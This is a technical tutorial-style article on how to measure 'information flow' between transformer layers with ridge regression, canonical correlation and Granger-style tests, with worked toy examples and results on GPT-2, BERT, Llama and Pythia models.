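# Measuring information flow between transformer layers with ridge regression, canonical correlation and Granger-style tests

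## Layers, activations and three meanings of information flow

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). A stack of layers then revises these vectors, one layer at a time, and the model predicts the next token from the vectors that leave the last layer. Anyone with access to the model's weights can record the vectors at every layer and measure how well the vectors at one layer predict those at another.

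Ridge regression fits a linear map from one layer's activations to another's, with a penalty on large weights. Canonical correlation finds a weighted sum of each layer's activations such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. A Granger-style test, named after the economist Clive Granger, checks whether adding a second source improves on the prediction from the first. Researchers often describe the results of all three as "information flow" between layers. Because of how layers work, that phrase covers claims of quite different strength, and high scores are easy to get for reasons that have little to do with what the model has learned.

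### What a layer computes

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for translation, with one stack of layers for the input sentence and another, the decoder, for the output. Most language models since then keep only the decoder. Write $h_t^{\ell}$ for the vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. This is the activation at that layer and position, and it has $d$ numbers. At the bottom, $h_t^{0}$ is the embedding, a learned vector for the token itself (some models add a code for the position). Leaving out normalisation, the layer equations that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* are

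$$m_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(h_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_t^{\ell-1})$$

$$h_t^{\ell} = m_t^{\ell} + \mathrm{FFN}^{\ell}(m_t^{\ell})$$

The attention block, $\mathrm{Attn}$, combines vectors from different positions using several heads that run in parallel. For position $t$, a head computes a weight for every position $j \le t$, based on how well a vector derived from $h_t^{\ell-1}$ matches one derived from $h_j^{\ell-1}$. The weights are positive and sum to one. The head multiplies each $h_j^{\ell-1}$ by its weight and by a learned matrix, then adds up the results.

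The feed-forward block, $\mathrm{FFN}$, works on one position at a time. It multiplies $m_t^{\ell}$ by a learned matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number (Vaswani and colleagues used $\max(0, z)$), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to $d$ numbers.

Both blocks add their output to what was there before. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Whatever layer 3 adds is still in the sum at layer 20, unless some layer in between adds its negative. This also connects non-adjacent layers. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) puts it, the output of any component can influence any component downstream. Each layer's contribution is the layer update, $u_t^{\ell} =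 h_t^{\ell} - h_t^{\ell-1}$.

The sum is exact only if nothing rescales the stream between layers. The 2017 design normalised the stream after each addition. Current models instead normalise the input to each block, as Ferrando and colleagues note, and do not rescale the stream.

A made-up layer with $d = 2$ shows the arithmetic. Suppose the text is "river bank", with embeddings $(2, 0)$ for "river" and $(0, 1)$ for "bank". At the second position, the single attention head puts weight ½ on each token, and its learned matrix leaves vectors unchanged. The attention output for "bank" is ½(2, 0) + ½(0, 1) = (1, 0.5), so the stream becomes (1, 1.5). The feed-forward block then adds $\max(0, m_1 + m_2 - 2)$ to the second number, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two numbers in the stream. That is 0.5 here, so the state after the layer is (1, 2). If the text is instead "savings bank", with $(0, 2)$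 for "savings", the same steps take "bank" to (0, 3). The layer update for "bank" is therefore (1, 1) in the first text and (0, 2) in the second, even though its starting vector is the same in both.

In real models the update is often small next to the vector it modifies. *Deja Vu* (2023) measured the cosine similarity between consecutive layers, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, it was around 0.99 for every consecutive pair from the second layer on, which the paper attributed to the residual connection. However, *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) ran GPT-2 on random tokens and found a similarity close to 0 between the embedding and the state at any later layer. The average length of the vectors grew almost elevenfold in the first layer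 alone. A low cosine does not rule out copying, because the embedding is still a short term in the sum and a regression may well be able to pick it out.

### From activations to a data matrix

One pass of the model over a text of $T$ tokens gives $T$ vectors at each layer. Stacked as rows they form a matrix $H^{\ell}$ with one row per token and one column per dimension, the arrangement that Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) use in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. For "river bank" in the example above, the matrices before and after the layer are

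$$H^{0} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{1} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

("River" comes first and can attend only to itself, so attention doubles it to (4, 0) and the feed-forward block then adds 2 to the second number.)

To compare two layers, an experimenter runs many texts through the model and stacks each layer's activations into a matrix with one row per token. The source layer's matrix $X$ is used to predict the target layer's matrix $Y$. Row $i$ of $X$ and row $i$ of $Y$ belong to the same token in the same text, and every method compares rows matched this way. With 10,000 tokens and a stream of 4,096 dimensions, $X$ and $Y$ each have 10,000 rows and 4,096 columns. The target can also be the layer update, and $Y$ then holds the differences $u_t^{\ell}$ instead of the full states.

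### Which activations can affect which

In a decoder, the causal mask restricts attention at position $t$ to positions 1 to $t$. Within one pass over a fixed text, the activation at position $t$ and layer $\ell$ can therefore affect activations at higher layers, both at position $t$ and at later positions. It cannot affect activations at earlier positions or lower layers.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) studies a model whose inputs include pairs of symbols A B, where each pair represents an edge in a graph. A head in the first layer copies information about A to the position of B. The study trained linear probes (linear classifiers that take activations as input) on 8,000 examples. After the first layer, the probes could extract both symbols at the position of B but not at the position of A, because the mask prevents information about B from reaching that position.

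The permitted influences form a graph. In the version of Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, each node is the state of one token at one stage, and each edge is one operation that carries a vector from node to node. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads, on a text of 100 tokens, has 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges. The mask accounts for the count:

- One head in one layer connects position $t$ to $t$ positions, which makes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 edges, or 161,600 for 32 heads.
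- Each position has three further edges, one through the feed-forward block and one past each of the two blocks, so 300 per layer.
- Thirty-one such layers give 5,018,900 edges. In the top layer only the last token bears on the next prediction, and that adds 32 × 100 + 3 = 3,203.

An edge in this graph marks a possible influence, and most edges seem to matter little for any one prediction. In ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, Kervadec and colleagues could recover the most likely next token from about a thousandth of the edges. With about a hundredth of the edges, they recovered 40 to 60 per cent of the probability that the full model spreads over possible next tokens.

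The graph also shows that the states of positions 1 to $t$ at one layer completely determine the state of position $t$ at the next layer, since the computation involves no randomness. The state of position $t$ alone is not enough to determine it. The word "bank" started from (0, 1) in both texts above but ended in different states.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, except for parameter settings of probability zero, two different prompts never give the same final state at the last token. They also found no collisions among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, at any layer of any model they tested. So the vector at position $t$ in practice identifies the whole text up to $t$, and with it every other activation that the text produces. In principle, then, any layer above the embedding can be predicted perfectly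 from any other at the same position, whether higher or lower.

This is less useful than it sounds. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest prompts were only 0.001 apart after the first layer, and a function that relies on gaps this small need not resemble a weighted sum. The theorem already implies that two layers are related, so showing that a relation exists adds nothing new. Ridge regression and canonical correlation measure how much of the relation is linear. The layer itself still takes the other positions as separate inputs.

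### Three claims in one phrase

"Information flows from layer A to layer B" can mean that the layers' activations are statistically dependent. Writing $x$ for the activation at A and $y$ for the activation at B, this means that $p(y \mid x) \neq p(y)$ for some values, so knowing $x$ changes the probabilities for $y$. Dependence has no direction, so knowing $y$ also changes the probabilities for $x$.

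Information flow can also mean predictive gain, where A improves a prediction made from other variables $Z$. Formally, $p(y \mid x, z) \neq p(y \mid z)$. Whether this holds depends on which variables $Z$ contains, so a claim of predictive gain is incomplete unless it specifies them.

Information flow can also mean that changing A causes a change in B. Recorded data alone cannot establish this. Testing it requires setting the activation at A to a different value, running the rest of the model, and observing B. This is practical in a transformer, for instance with activation patching, which inserts an activation from another run.

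*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar division to research on language models. It borrows from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who separates questions of association ("Does A correlate with B?") from questions of intervention ("Does changing A change B?"). Predictive gain measures association, even when it looks directional, because it comes from observed data alone. In the paper's running example, activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request. Refusal is then decodable from that layer, but the layer may not compute it, since earlier layers might encode some other concept that affects both the layer's activations and the refusal.

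Four toy systems of coin flips, with every variable 0 or 1, show how far the claims come apart.

| How the values arise | Are A and B dependent? | Does A improve a prediction from Z? | Does changing A change B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z is a coin flip; A and B both copy Z | yes | no | no |
| Z is a coin flip; A copies Z; B copies A | yes | no | yes |
| A and Z are separate flips; B is 1 when they differ | no | yes | yes |
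| A hidden flip sets both A and B; Z is a separate flip | yes | yes | no |

If $A$ and $B$ both copy $Z$, all three variables are 0 in half the records and 1 in the other half. The records are the same if $A$ copies $Z$ and $B$ copies $A$, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the two systems. This matters for transformers because their layers form a chain. If $Z$ holds the full state of an intermediate layer, then once $Z$ is known, an earlier layer adds nothing to a prediction of later layers, even though it caused them.

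Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, found the same split in a richer deterministic system, a cellular automaton. This is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once by a fixed rule based on their own state and their two neighbours' states. In large regions that settle into a repeating pattern, a cell's own past predicts its next state almost perfectly, so the predictive gain from a neighbour is nearly zero. The causal measure stays high because changing the neighbour would still change the cell. Averaged over the whole run, the gain from the left neighbour was 0.080 bits given the cell's own past, and 0.193 bits when $Z$ also included the right neighbour. The causal measure was 0.523 bits.

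The literature does not use "information flow" consistently. Lizier and Prokopenko reserve the term for causal effect and call predictive gain "information transfer". *Information Flow Routes* (2024) uses it for a graph like the one above and extracts the important edges by attribution, without intervening on activations.

A change in one layer's activations is almost certain to have some causal effect on the next layer at the same position, because the residual connection carries the change forward. Finding a specific channel between layers would be more interesting. *Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers, describes such a channel in GPT-2. It is a three-dimensional subspace of the activations that indexes the items of a list by position, and later layers depend on it.

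### Innocent sources of dependence

A high score between two layers may come from such a channel or from any of the following, and the score alone does not show which.

- Copying by the residual stream: the target contains the source as a term in a sum, which inflates any measure of fit between full states. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024) found that the relation between successive layers became significantly less linear after subtracting the previous layer's state.
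- Overfitting: a linear map between two layers of 4,096 dimensions has about 16.8 million weights, enough to fit accidents of the sample.
- Correlated neighbouring tokens: tokens from one text share a topic and a context, so 10,000 rows carry less evidence than 10,000 independent draws would.
- Token identity: both layers hold traces of which token stands at the position, and that alone lets one predict the other. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) deals with a related worry by fitting a ridge map from static word vectors, which ignore context, to the activations and removing the part that the map predicts; as a check, it repeats the removal with the vectors assigned to the wrong items.
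- The architecture itself: a transformer with random weights also adds to a stream and mixes positions, so its layers predict one another before any training.

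## Predicting one layer from another with ridge regression

When one layer predicts another, the two most important mundane explanations are overfitting and copying by the residual stream. The ridge penalty limits overfitting but does not address copying, which requires a baseline and often a different prediction target.

### The ridge fit

Take the source matrix $X$ and the target matrix $Y$, with each column's mean subtracted. Ridge regression chooses the weight matrix $W$ that minimises

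$$\|Y - XW\|_F^2 + \lambda \|W\|_F^2.$$

The first term is the squared prediction error, added up over all tokens and all target dimensions. The second is the sum of the squared weights, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how heavily it counts. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives $(X^\top X + \lambda I)W = X^\top Y$, and therefore

$$\hat W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary least squares. Each column of $\hat W$ predicts one target dimension separately, so a 4,096-dimensional target involves 4,096 regressions with the same source and penalty.

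As an example with one source dimension and one target dimension, we fit ridge regression on three tokens with source values −1, 0 and 1 and target values −1.6, 0.2 and 1.4. Then $X^\top X = 2$ and $X^\top Y = 3$, so the weight is $3/(2+\lambda)$. We use four more tokens as validation data, with source values −2, −1, 1 and 2 and target values −1.8, −1.2, 1.2 and 1.8. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the total squared prediction error to the total squared deviation of the target from its mean.

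| Penalty λ | Weight | R² on the fitting tokens | R² on the validation tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.987 | 0.673 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.877 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.548 | 0.759 |

The unpenalised fit always has the highest R² on the tokens used to fit it, but here it has the lowest of the three on the validation tokens, where λ = 1 does best. Because the validation tokens were used to choose λ, the reported R² should come from a third set. All three sets should come from different documents, because tokens from the same document resemble one another.

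*From Associations to Activations* (2026) chooses the ridge penalty λ in a typical way. The study uses ridge regression to predict the similarity of a model's vectors for two words from five other measures of the words' similarity. For each of 15 values of λ between 0.01 and 1,000,000, it splits the fitting data into five parts, fits on four and scores on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring. It then reports R² on words held out of the fit. The range of λ has to be wide because a suitable value depends on the number of rows and the units of the source.

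The ridge penalty shrinks weights most along the directions in which the source activations vary least. Along each principal direction of the source (found by principal component analysis), ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weights by $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$, where $s^2$ is the sum of squares of the source activations along that direction. With $\lambda = 1$, a direction with $s^2 = 100$ keeps 99 per cent of its weight, and a direction with $s^2 = 0.1$ keeps 9 per cent.

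Transformer activations vary little along many directions. In the independent preprint *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) found that the input to a feed-forward block in GPT-2 varied about 30 million times as much along its highest-variance direction as along its lowest. Least squares divides by these variances, so a little noise in a low-variance direction can produce very large weights.

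The size of λ therefore means little without the number of tokens. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) set λ to 0.01 and fitted on 10,000 tokens. A direction with variance 1 then has $s^2 = 10{,}000$, and its coefficient shrinks by about a millionth. Only directions with a variance of around a millionth or less shrink much, so for most purposes this is ordinary least squares with a small penalty for numerical stability.

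Solving for $\hat W$ with the formula also works better than training a linear layer by gradient descent. For the feed-forward block in GPT-2's second layer, Whipp got an R² of only about 0.25 after 3,000 training steps, while the exact solution scored 0.95. The trained layer needed about 50,000 steps to match that. Stopping at 3,000 would have made the block look strongly nonlinear.

### Scoring a target with many dimensions

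Each target dimension $j$ has its own held-out R²,

$$R_j^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_{ij} - \hat y_{ij})^2}{\sum_i (y_{ij} - \bar y_j)^2},$$

where $i$ runs over tokens that played no part in the fit. It is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for a prediction no better than the mean $\bar y_j$, and negative for anything worse.

There are two common ways to get a single number for the layer. One is to average the $R_j^2$ over dimensions. The other, pooling, adds up the numerators over all dimensions, adds up the denominators, and divides once. Pooling is the same as a weighted average in which each dimension counts in proportion to its variance $v_j$:

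$$R^2_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_j v_j R_j^2}{\sum_j v_j}.$$

Pooled R² can differ greatly from the average R² across dimensions. Suppose a target has ten dimensions, nine with variance 1 and one with variance 991. If a map predicts the high-variance dimension perfectly and explains none of the variance in the others, the pooled R² is 0.991 and the average is 0.1.

Real models are quite like this. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, describe massive activations, exceptionally large values in a few dimensions, as pervasive in large language models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer, from which residual connections carry them to later layers. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports the same persistence in a GPT model, and finds that without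 residual connections the large values still emerge in early layers but mostly don't spread to later ones. So the dimensions that weigh most in a pooled score are also ones that the residual stream copies from layer to layer.

Whipp predicts the output of each feed-forward block from its input by exact least squares, using about 15,000 tokens of Wikipedia text with a fifth held out. The three models each have 12 layers and 768 dimensions. The preprint reports the pooled R², the median R² over dimensions, and an effective rank, which is the number of directions a linear map needs to reach 90 per cent of the full score.

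| Feed-forward block | Pooled R² | Median R² over dimensions | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, third layer | 0.996 | 0.16 | 1 |
| GPT-2, second layer | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1 |
| GPT-2, first layer | 0.79 | 0.63 | 202 |
| llama-160m, first layer | 0.96 | 0.68 | 193 |
| Pythia-160m, first layer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 |

The block with the highest pooled score, 0.996, has the lowest median. Half of its dimensions have an R² of 0.16 or less, so at least 84 per cent of their variance goes unpredicted. Since only 0.4 per cent of the block's total variance goes unpredicted, those 384 dimensions together hold at most about half a per cent of the total, and how well they are predicted barely affects the pooled score.

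*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026), a company preprint, gives evidence that dimensions with so little variance still matter. After GPT-2's fourth layer, two principal directions out of 768 hold 90 per cent of the residual stream's variance. When Salfati kept only the eight directions with the most variance in the middle layers, about 95 per cent of the variance remained, but perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441. (Perplexity measures prediction error; a value of 47 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it chose among 47 equally likely tokens.) Even with 256 directions and 99.9 per cent of the variance, perplexity was 145.

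Averaging over dimensions gives a dimension that hardly varies as much weight as any other, and one badly negative $R_j^2$ can drag the average down. The median is less sensitive to such outliers. Pooling can make even a poor fit look better. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, Whipp found a pooled R² of 0.04 to 0.07 for two feed-forward blocks, with medians of −0.02 and −0.21. It seems best to report both a pooled score and a median, and to be suspicious when they disagree.

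### Copying and the identity baseline

Suppose a layer adds to its input $x$ an update $u$ that is unrelated to $x$ and has a tenth of its variance. The new state $y = x + u$ has 1.1 times the variance of $x$. The best prediction of $y$ from $x$ is $x$ itself, which misses only the update, so R² is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The regression on full states therefore has a high R² even though the R² for predicting the update from $x$ is 0.

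Four tokens are enough to check this, as long as the update is uncorrelated with the source:

| Token | State before, $x$ | Update, $u$ | State after, $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The variances are 10, 1 and 11. The least-squares weight for $y$ is 40/40 = 1 and the squared error is 4 out of 44, so R² is 0.909. For $u$, the weight and R² are both 0.

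The two scores always have a simple relation. Under least squares, the map that best predicts $y$ is the identity plus the map that best predicts $u$. Both regressions then leave exactly the same errors, and only the variance in the denominator differs:

$$1 - R^2_{\text{state}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}\,\bigl(1 - R^2_{\text{update}}\bigr).$$

In the example, the ratio of variances is 1/11, so the score for the state only rises from 0.909 to 1 as the score for the update rises from 0 to 1. A layer whose update is half predictable would score 0.955, and few readers would notice the difference in a chart of full-state scores.

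Any regression between full states therefore needs a baseline: the identity map, which predicts that the target equals the source. In the example, this baseline also scores 0.909, so the fitted map has learned nothing beyond copying. For adjacent layers, the layer update is a more informative target because the copied part is removed before fitting.

The choice of target also changes the effect of the ridge penalty. When the target is the full state, the penalty shrinks the map towards zero and so away from the identity map, which copies the input. With λ = 10 in the four-token example, the weight for $y$ falls from 1 to 0.8 and R² falls to 0.873, which is lower than the identity map's R². When the target is the update, shrinking the weights towards zero moves the prediction towards no change, which is a much more sensible default.

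Neither precaution fully accounts for a layer that only rescales the state. If a layer halves the state, the identity map scores 0 and a fitted map scores 1. The update, which is −½ times the source, is also perfectly predictable. If a layer doubles the state, the identity map scores 0.75. A map that multiplies the source by one fitted number, the same for all dimensions, would score 1 in both cases and adds almost no computation.

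### Linear maps between the layers of GPT-2 and BERT

In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) compared fitted maps with the identity map for every pair of layers in two older models, a 48-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer BERT. BERT fills in masked words, and its attention runs in both directions. They fitted the maps by least squares without a penalty on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested them on 3,000 others, using one random position per sentence. They averaged R² over dimensions to keep a few large dimensions from dominating the result.

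The fitted maps beat the identity map in both models. In BERT, the identity map failed completely between most pairs of layers, so copying cannot be the main reason for the fitted maps' scores there. Yom Din and colleagues conclude that these models have more linear structure than the residual connection explains, and leave open where it comes from. Some of it may be rescaling of the kind described above.

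They also tested whether a predicted state is good enough to use. They predicted the final state from an earlier layer, converted it into next-token probabilities as the model itself would, and checked where the most likely token ranked in the full model's output. For GPT-2's early layers, this token ranked first in 28 to 45 per cent of cases and in the top ten in 62 to 82 per cent. At every layer up to the 44th, the share ranked first was more than 20 percentage points higher than with the identity map. In BERT's first ten layers, the identity map's most likely token was almost never even in the full model's top ten.

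These are large gains for a single matrix, but part of the agreement could arise because an early state largely reflects the current token, which alone narrows down the next one. The maps do not depend much on the type of text. In GPT-2, swapping maps between Wikipedia and news articles lowered the rate of matching first choices by a relative 5.5 and 8 per cent.

In a 24-layer GPT-2, Yom Din and colleagues then replaced one type of component at a time, in all layers from a given one upwards, with a linear map from its input to its output. Replacing attention did less damage than replacing the feed-forward blocks or normalisation. This is surprising, because only attention brings in information from other positions, and its linear replacement uses only the token's own position. They suggest that attention has often gathered the context it needs in the early layers. They also suggest that replacing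 the other components degrades the input to later attention blocks, which may explain part of the difference.

*Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* looked at consecutive layers in GPT, LLaMA, OPT, BLOOM and other decoders, and reported a linearity of 0.99. Its score starts from centred matrices of activations and divides each by the square root of its sum of squares:

$$\text{linearity} = 1 - \min_A \left\| \frac{X}{\|X\|_F}A - \frac{Y}{\|Y\|_F} \right\|_F^2.$$

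The paper presents this as a generalised Procrustes similarity in which $A$ can be any matrix, not only a rotation or reflection as in the original. Because $A$ can absorb the scale of $X$, the expression equals $1 - \min_A \|XA - Y\|_F^2 / \|Y\|_F^2$. This is a pooled R² for unpenalised regression between full states, computed on the same tokens used to fit the regression. It does not correct for large dimensions, overfitting or copying.

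By the relation above, an unpredictable update with 1 per cent of the new state's variance would produce a score of exactly 0.99. The paper gives the small size of the updates as a partial explanation, and, as the first section mentioned, linearity fell significantly once the previous state was subtracted. The paper shows that fall only in a chart, but another result puts a lower limit on its size. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task, raised the score for updates in all seven models tested. For OPT-1.3B on a question-answering task, the increase was 0.382. Since the score cannot exceed 1, it must have been 0.62 or lower before fine-tuning.

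The paper also plots the errors for individual tokens in OPT-1.3B. In some layers the errors have a long tail, with a few tokens fitted very badly. This can happen even when the score is 0.99, and the paper hypothesizes that these rare cases strongly influence what the model does.

### Predicting one attention head from others

Regression can also relate parts of layers, such as attention heads. An attention head compares a query vector, derived from the current position, with a key vector, derived from another position, and then passes along a value vector. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how well regression predicts one head's queries, keys and values from those of other heads for the same token.

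The study ran 150 text sequences, about 30,000 tokens, through models including Llama-3.1 8B. It fitted an ordinary least squares regression for every pair of heads in which the predictor was in the same layer as the target or a lower one. For each target head, it then fitted the best few predictors jointly. For keys in Llama, the mean R² was 0.71 with three predictors and 0.76 with five. With five, more than three quarters of the target heads had an R² above 0.72.

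The study does not describe a held-out set for these figures, and the predictors were chosen by their R² on the data. Five heads of 128 numbers each give 640 weights per target dimension, fitted on 30,000 tokens, so overfitting probably raises R² by only a few hundredths. The figures for single pairs are less certain, because the share with an R² above 0.5 is given as 75 per cent in one passage and roughly half in another.

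Most of the best predictors in the trained models are in the same layer as their target. Heads in one layer compute their keys by multiplying the same state by different matrices, so they cannot influence one another. A high R² between them means that their matrices pick out overlapping parts of the shared input, not that information flows from one head to the other.

The unexplained quarter of the variance also matters. The study rebuilt half of Llama's heads from the others while the model solved mathematics problems. Average accuracy over several tests was 36.8 per cent with nothing replaced, 34.8 with half of the keys rebuilt, 32.5 with half of the values and 30.0 with half of both. In programming, accuracy fell from 58 to 20 per cent with key and value maps fitted on mathematics text, and to 40 per cent with maps fitted on code.

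### Replacing feed-forward blocks with linear maps

Feed-forward blocks are a cleaner test case than whole layers. A feed-forward block processes each position separately, so the regression uses the block's full input. The target is the block's output before it is added to the residual stream, so it contains no direct copy of the source.

Whipp found no pattern across depth that held for all models. In GPT-2, the pooled R² rose from 0.79 in the first block to 0.996 in the third, fell to 0.22 by the ninth and returned to 0.71 in the twelfth. Pythia-160m has the same size and the same kind of nonlinear function, but its R² was 0.45 in the second block, compared with 0.95 for GPT-2, and 0.99 in the last. The profile therefore depends on the individual trained model and cannot be predicted from the design. It hardly depended on the text, since the profiles for Wikipedia, *Moby-Dick* and a book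 of mathematical puzzles correlated at 0.95 or above.

Balogh, also an independent preprint, fits a ridge map to each feed-forward block, replaces only that block with the map, and records the rise in perplexity. The table gives the layers with the smallest and largest rises among those tested in each model. The preprint tested only a sample of five or six layers in each of the three smaller Pythia models.

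| Model | Parameters | Cheapest layer | Rise in perplexity | Most expensive layer | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 9th | 1.6% | 24th | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 6th | 0.38% | 32nd | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 162 million | 6th | 8.6% | 3rd | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 405 million | 13th | 3.1% | 7th | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 1.0 billion | 7th | 7.4% | 3rd | 31.7% |
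| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 11th | 1.9% | 1st | 513.2% |

Replacing a block with a linear map can reduce performance only slightly either because the map imitates the block well or because the block contributes little. The small reductions therefore don't fully support Balogh's reading that most of these computations are nearly linear.

Whipp's scores for the smallest GPT-2 rate the middle blocks as the least linear, at 0.22 to 0.40, while in GPT-2 Medium the middle blocks are among those that can be replaced with the least harm to the model. This contrast is only suggestive of a difference between how linear a block is and how much harm replacing it does, because the two models differ in size.

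A linear map with a high R² can also make a model's predictions much worse. In llama-160m, Whipp replaced the first feed-forward block with a linear map that had a pooled R² of 0.96, and perplexity rose by 76 points from about 41. In GPT-2, the map for the first block had an R² of only 0.79 but raised perplexity by 2.6 points. A small error in an early layer passes through all the later layers, and a pooled R² doesn't measure how sensitive those layers are to the part that the map gets wrong.

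The average increase in loss can also hide a minority of difficult tokens. In the 13th layer of GPT-2 Medium, Balogh found that the linear map raised the prediction loss by 0.003 for the median token and by at least 0.45 for the worst 5 per cent. Which tokens are difficult depends on the context. Of the token types that needed the nonlinear block in one set of Wikipedia articles and reappeared in another, only 31.5 per cent still needed it.

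Salfati applied ridge regression to the updates of whole layers, including attention. In Mistral 7B, R² rose from 0.17 in the first layer to 0.58 in the 16th and 0.93 in the last. In GPT-2 it was about 0.95 at every depth. These values are hard to compare with Whipp's and are probably too high. Salfati apparently computed R² on the same 8,192 tokens used for the fit. With 4,096 weights per target dimension, unpenalised regression would reach about 0.5 on pure noise. The formula also divides by the raw sum of squares instead of the sum of squared deviations from the mean, so any constant part of the update counts as variance to predict.

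The same preprint's results on replacing layers are better supported, because Salfati tested the replacements on held-out text. Replacing Mistral's last layer with a linear map raised perplexity by 1.71 points. Replacing five layers one after another raised it by 151 points, and R² fell from 0.94 to 0.60 over the sequence. Each replacement changes the activations that the next layer receives, so a map fitted on the old activations may not fit the new ones. Balogh had better results by fine-tuning the rest of GPT-2 Medium after each replacement. With five feed-forward blocks made linear, the model matched its original perplexity.

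### Reading high and low scores

A high held-out R² for the layer update indicates that, on text like the test text, a linear rule can recover most of the update's variance from the source. It does not show that the layer uses this rule or that the source caused the update, as the example of attention heads sharing an input illustrates. It also does not show the direction of influence. In the four-token example, predicting the earlier state from the later one also gives an R² of 0.909, because R² equals the squared correlation when each side has one dimension.

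Low scores are easier to misread, because a linear map can miss a strong nonlinear relationship. In the same example, the update is 1 whenever the source is 4 or −4 and −1 whenever the source is 2 or −2, so the source determines it completely, yet the linear fit has an R² of 0. Feed-forward blocks in real models show the same effect. For the second block of llama-160m, Whipp got an R² of 0.40 with a linear map and 0.48 with a small two-layer network. The block computes its output from that input alone, so the roughly half of the variance left unexplained is nonlinear structure that neither fit captured.

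For whole layers, a low score can also mean that the source leaves out other token positions. In the first section's example, "bank" has the same starting vector in both contexts, but its update is (1, 1) after "river" and (0, 2) after "savings". The best prediction from that vector is the average update, (0.5, 1.5), which has an R² of 0 on these two tokens. A regression can predict the difference only if the source includes the previous word's position.

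## Canonical correlation between layers

A few high-variance directions can determine a pooled R². Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, ignores variance, so a weighted sum of activations that hardly varies counts as much as one that accounts for most of the layer's variance.

### Computing the canonical correlations

CCA uses the same matrices as ridge regression and has three steps:

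1. Centre both matrices by subtracting each column's mean. With $n$ tokens, the covariance matrices are then $S_{XX} = X^\top X/n$, $S_{YY} = Y^\top Y/n$ and $S_{XY} = X^\top Y/n$.
2. Whiten each layer by multiplying $X$ by $S_{XX}^{-1/2}$ and $Y$ by $S_{YY}^{-1/2}$. Every direction in a whitened layer has variance 1, and its dimensions do not correlate with one another.
3. Take the singular values of the cross-covariance between the whitened layers:

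$$S_{XX}^{-1/2}\, S_{XY}\, S_{YY}^{-1/2} = U\,\mathrm{diag}(\rho_1, \dots, \rho_p)\,V^\top.$$

Here $p$ is the number of dimensions in the narrower layer. The largest value, $\rho_1$, is the highest possible correlation between a weighted sum of the source activations and a weighted sum of the target activations. The next, $\rho_2$, is the highest correlation between sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. The sums that reach these correlations are the canonical variables.

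Suppose a signal $s$ has variance 1 and an unrelated signal $r$ has variance 99. The source has two dimensions, which hold $s + r$ and $r$, and the target has one, which holds $s$. The target correlates at only 0.1 with $s + r$ and not at all with $r$. CCA subtracts one source dimension from the other, recovers $s$, and finds a canonical correlation of 1. (Least squares would find the same combination.)

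A survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), lists two standard ways to summarise the correlations in one number:

$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{p}\sum_i \rho_i, \qquad R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_i \rho_i^2.$$

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that the mean squared correlation is also the R² of a linear regression whose target has been whitened. Both the mean and the mean square can hide how the correlations are distributed. For example, the mean is 0.5 if every correlation between two layers is 0.5, but also if half of them are 1 and half are 0.

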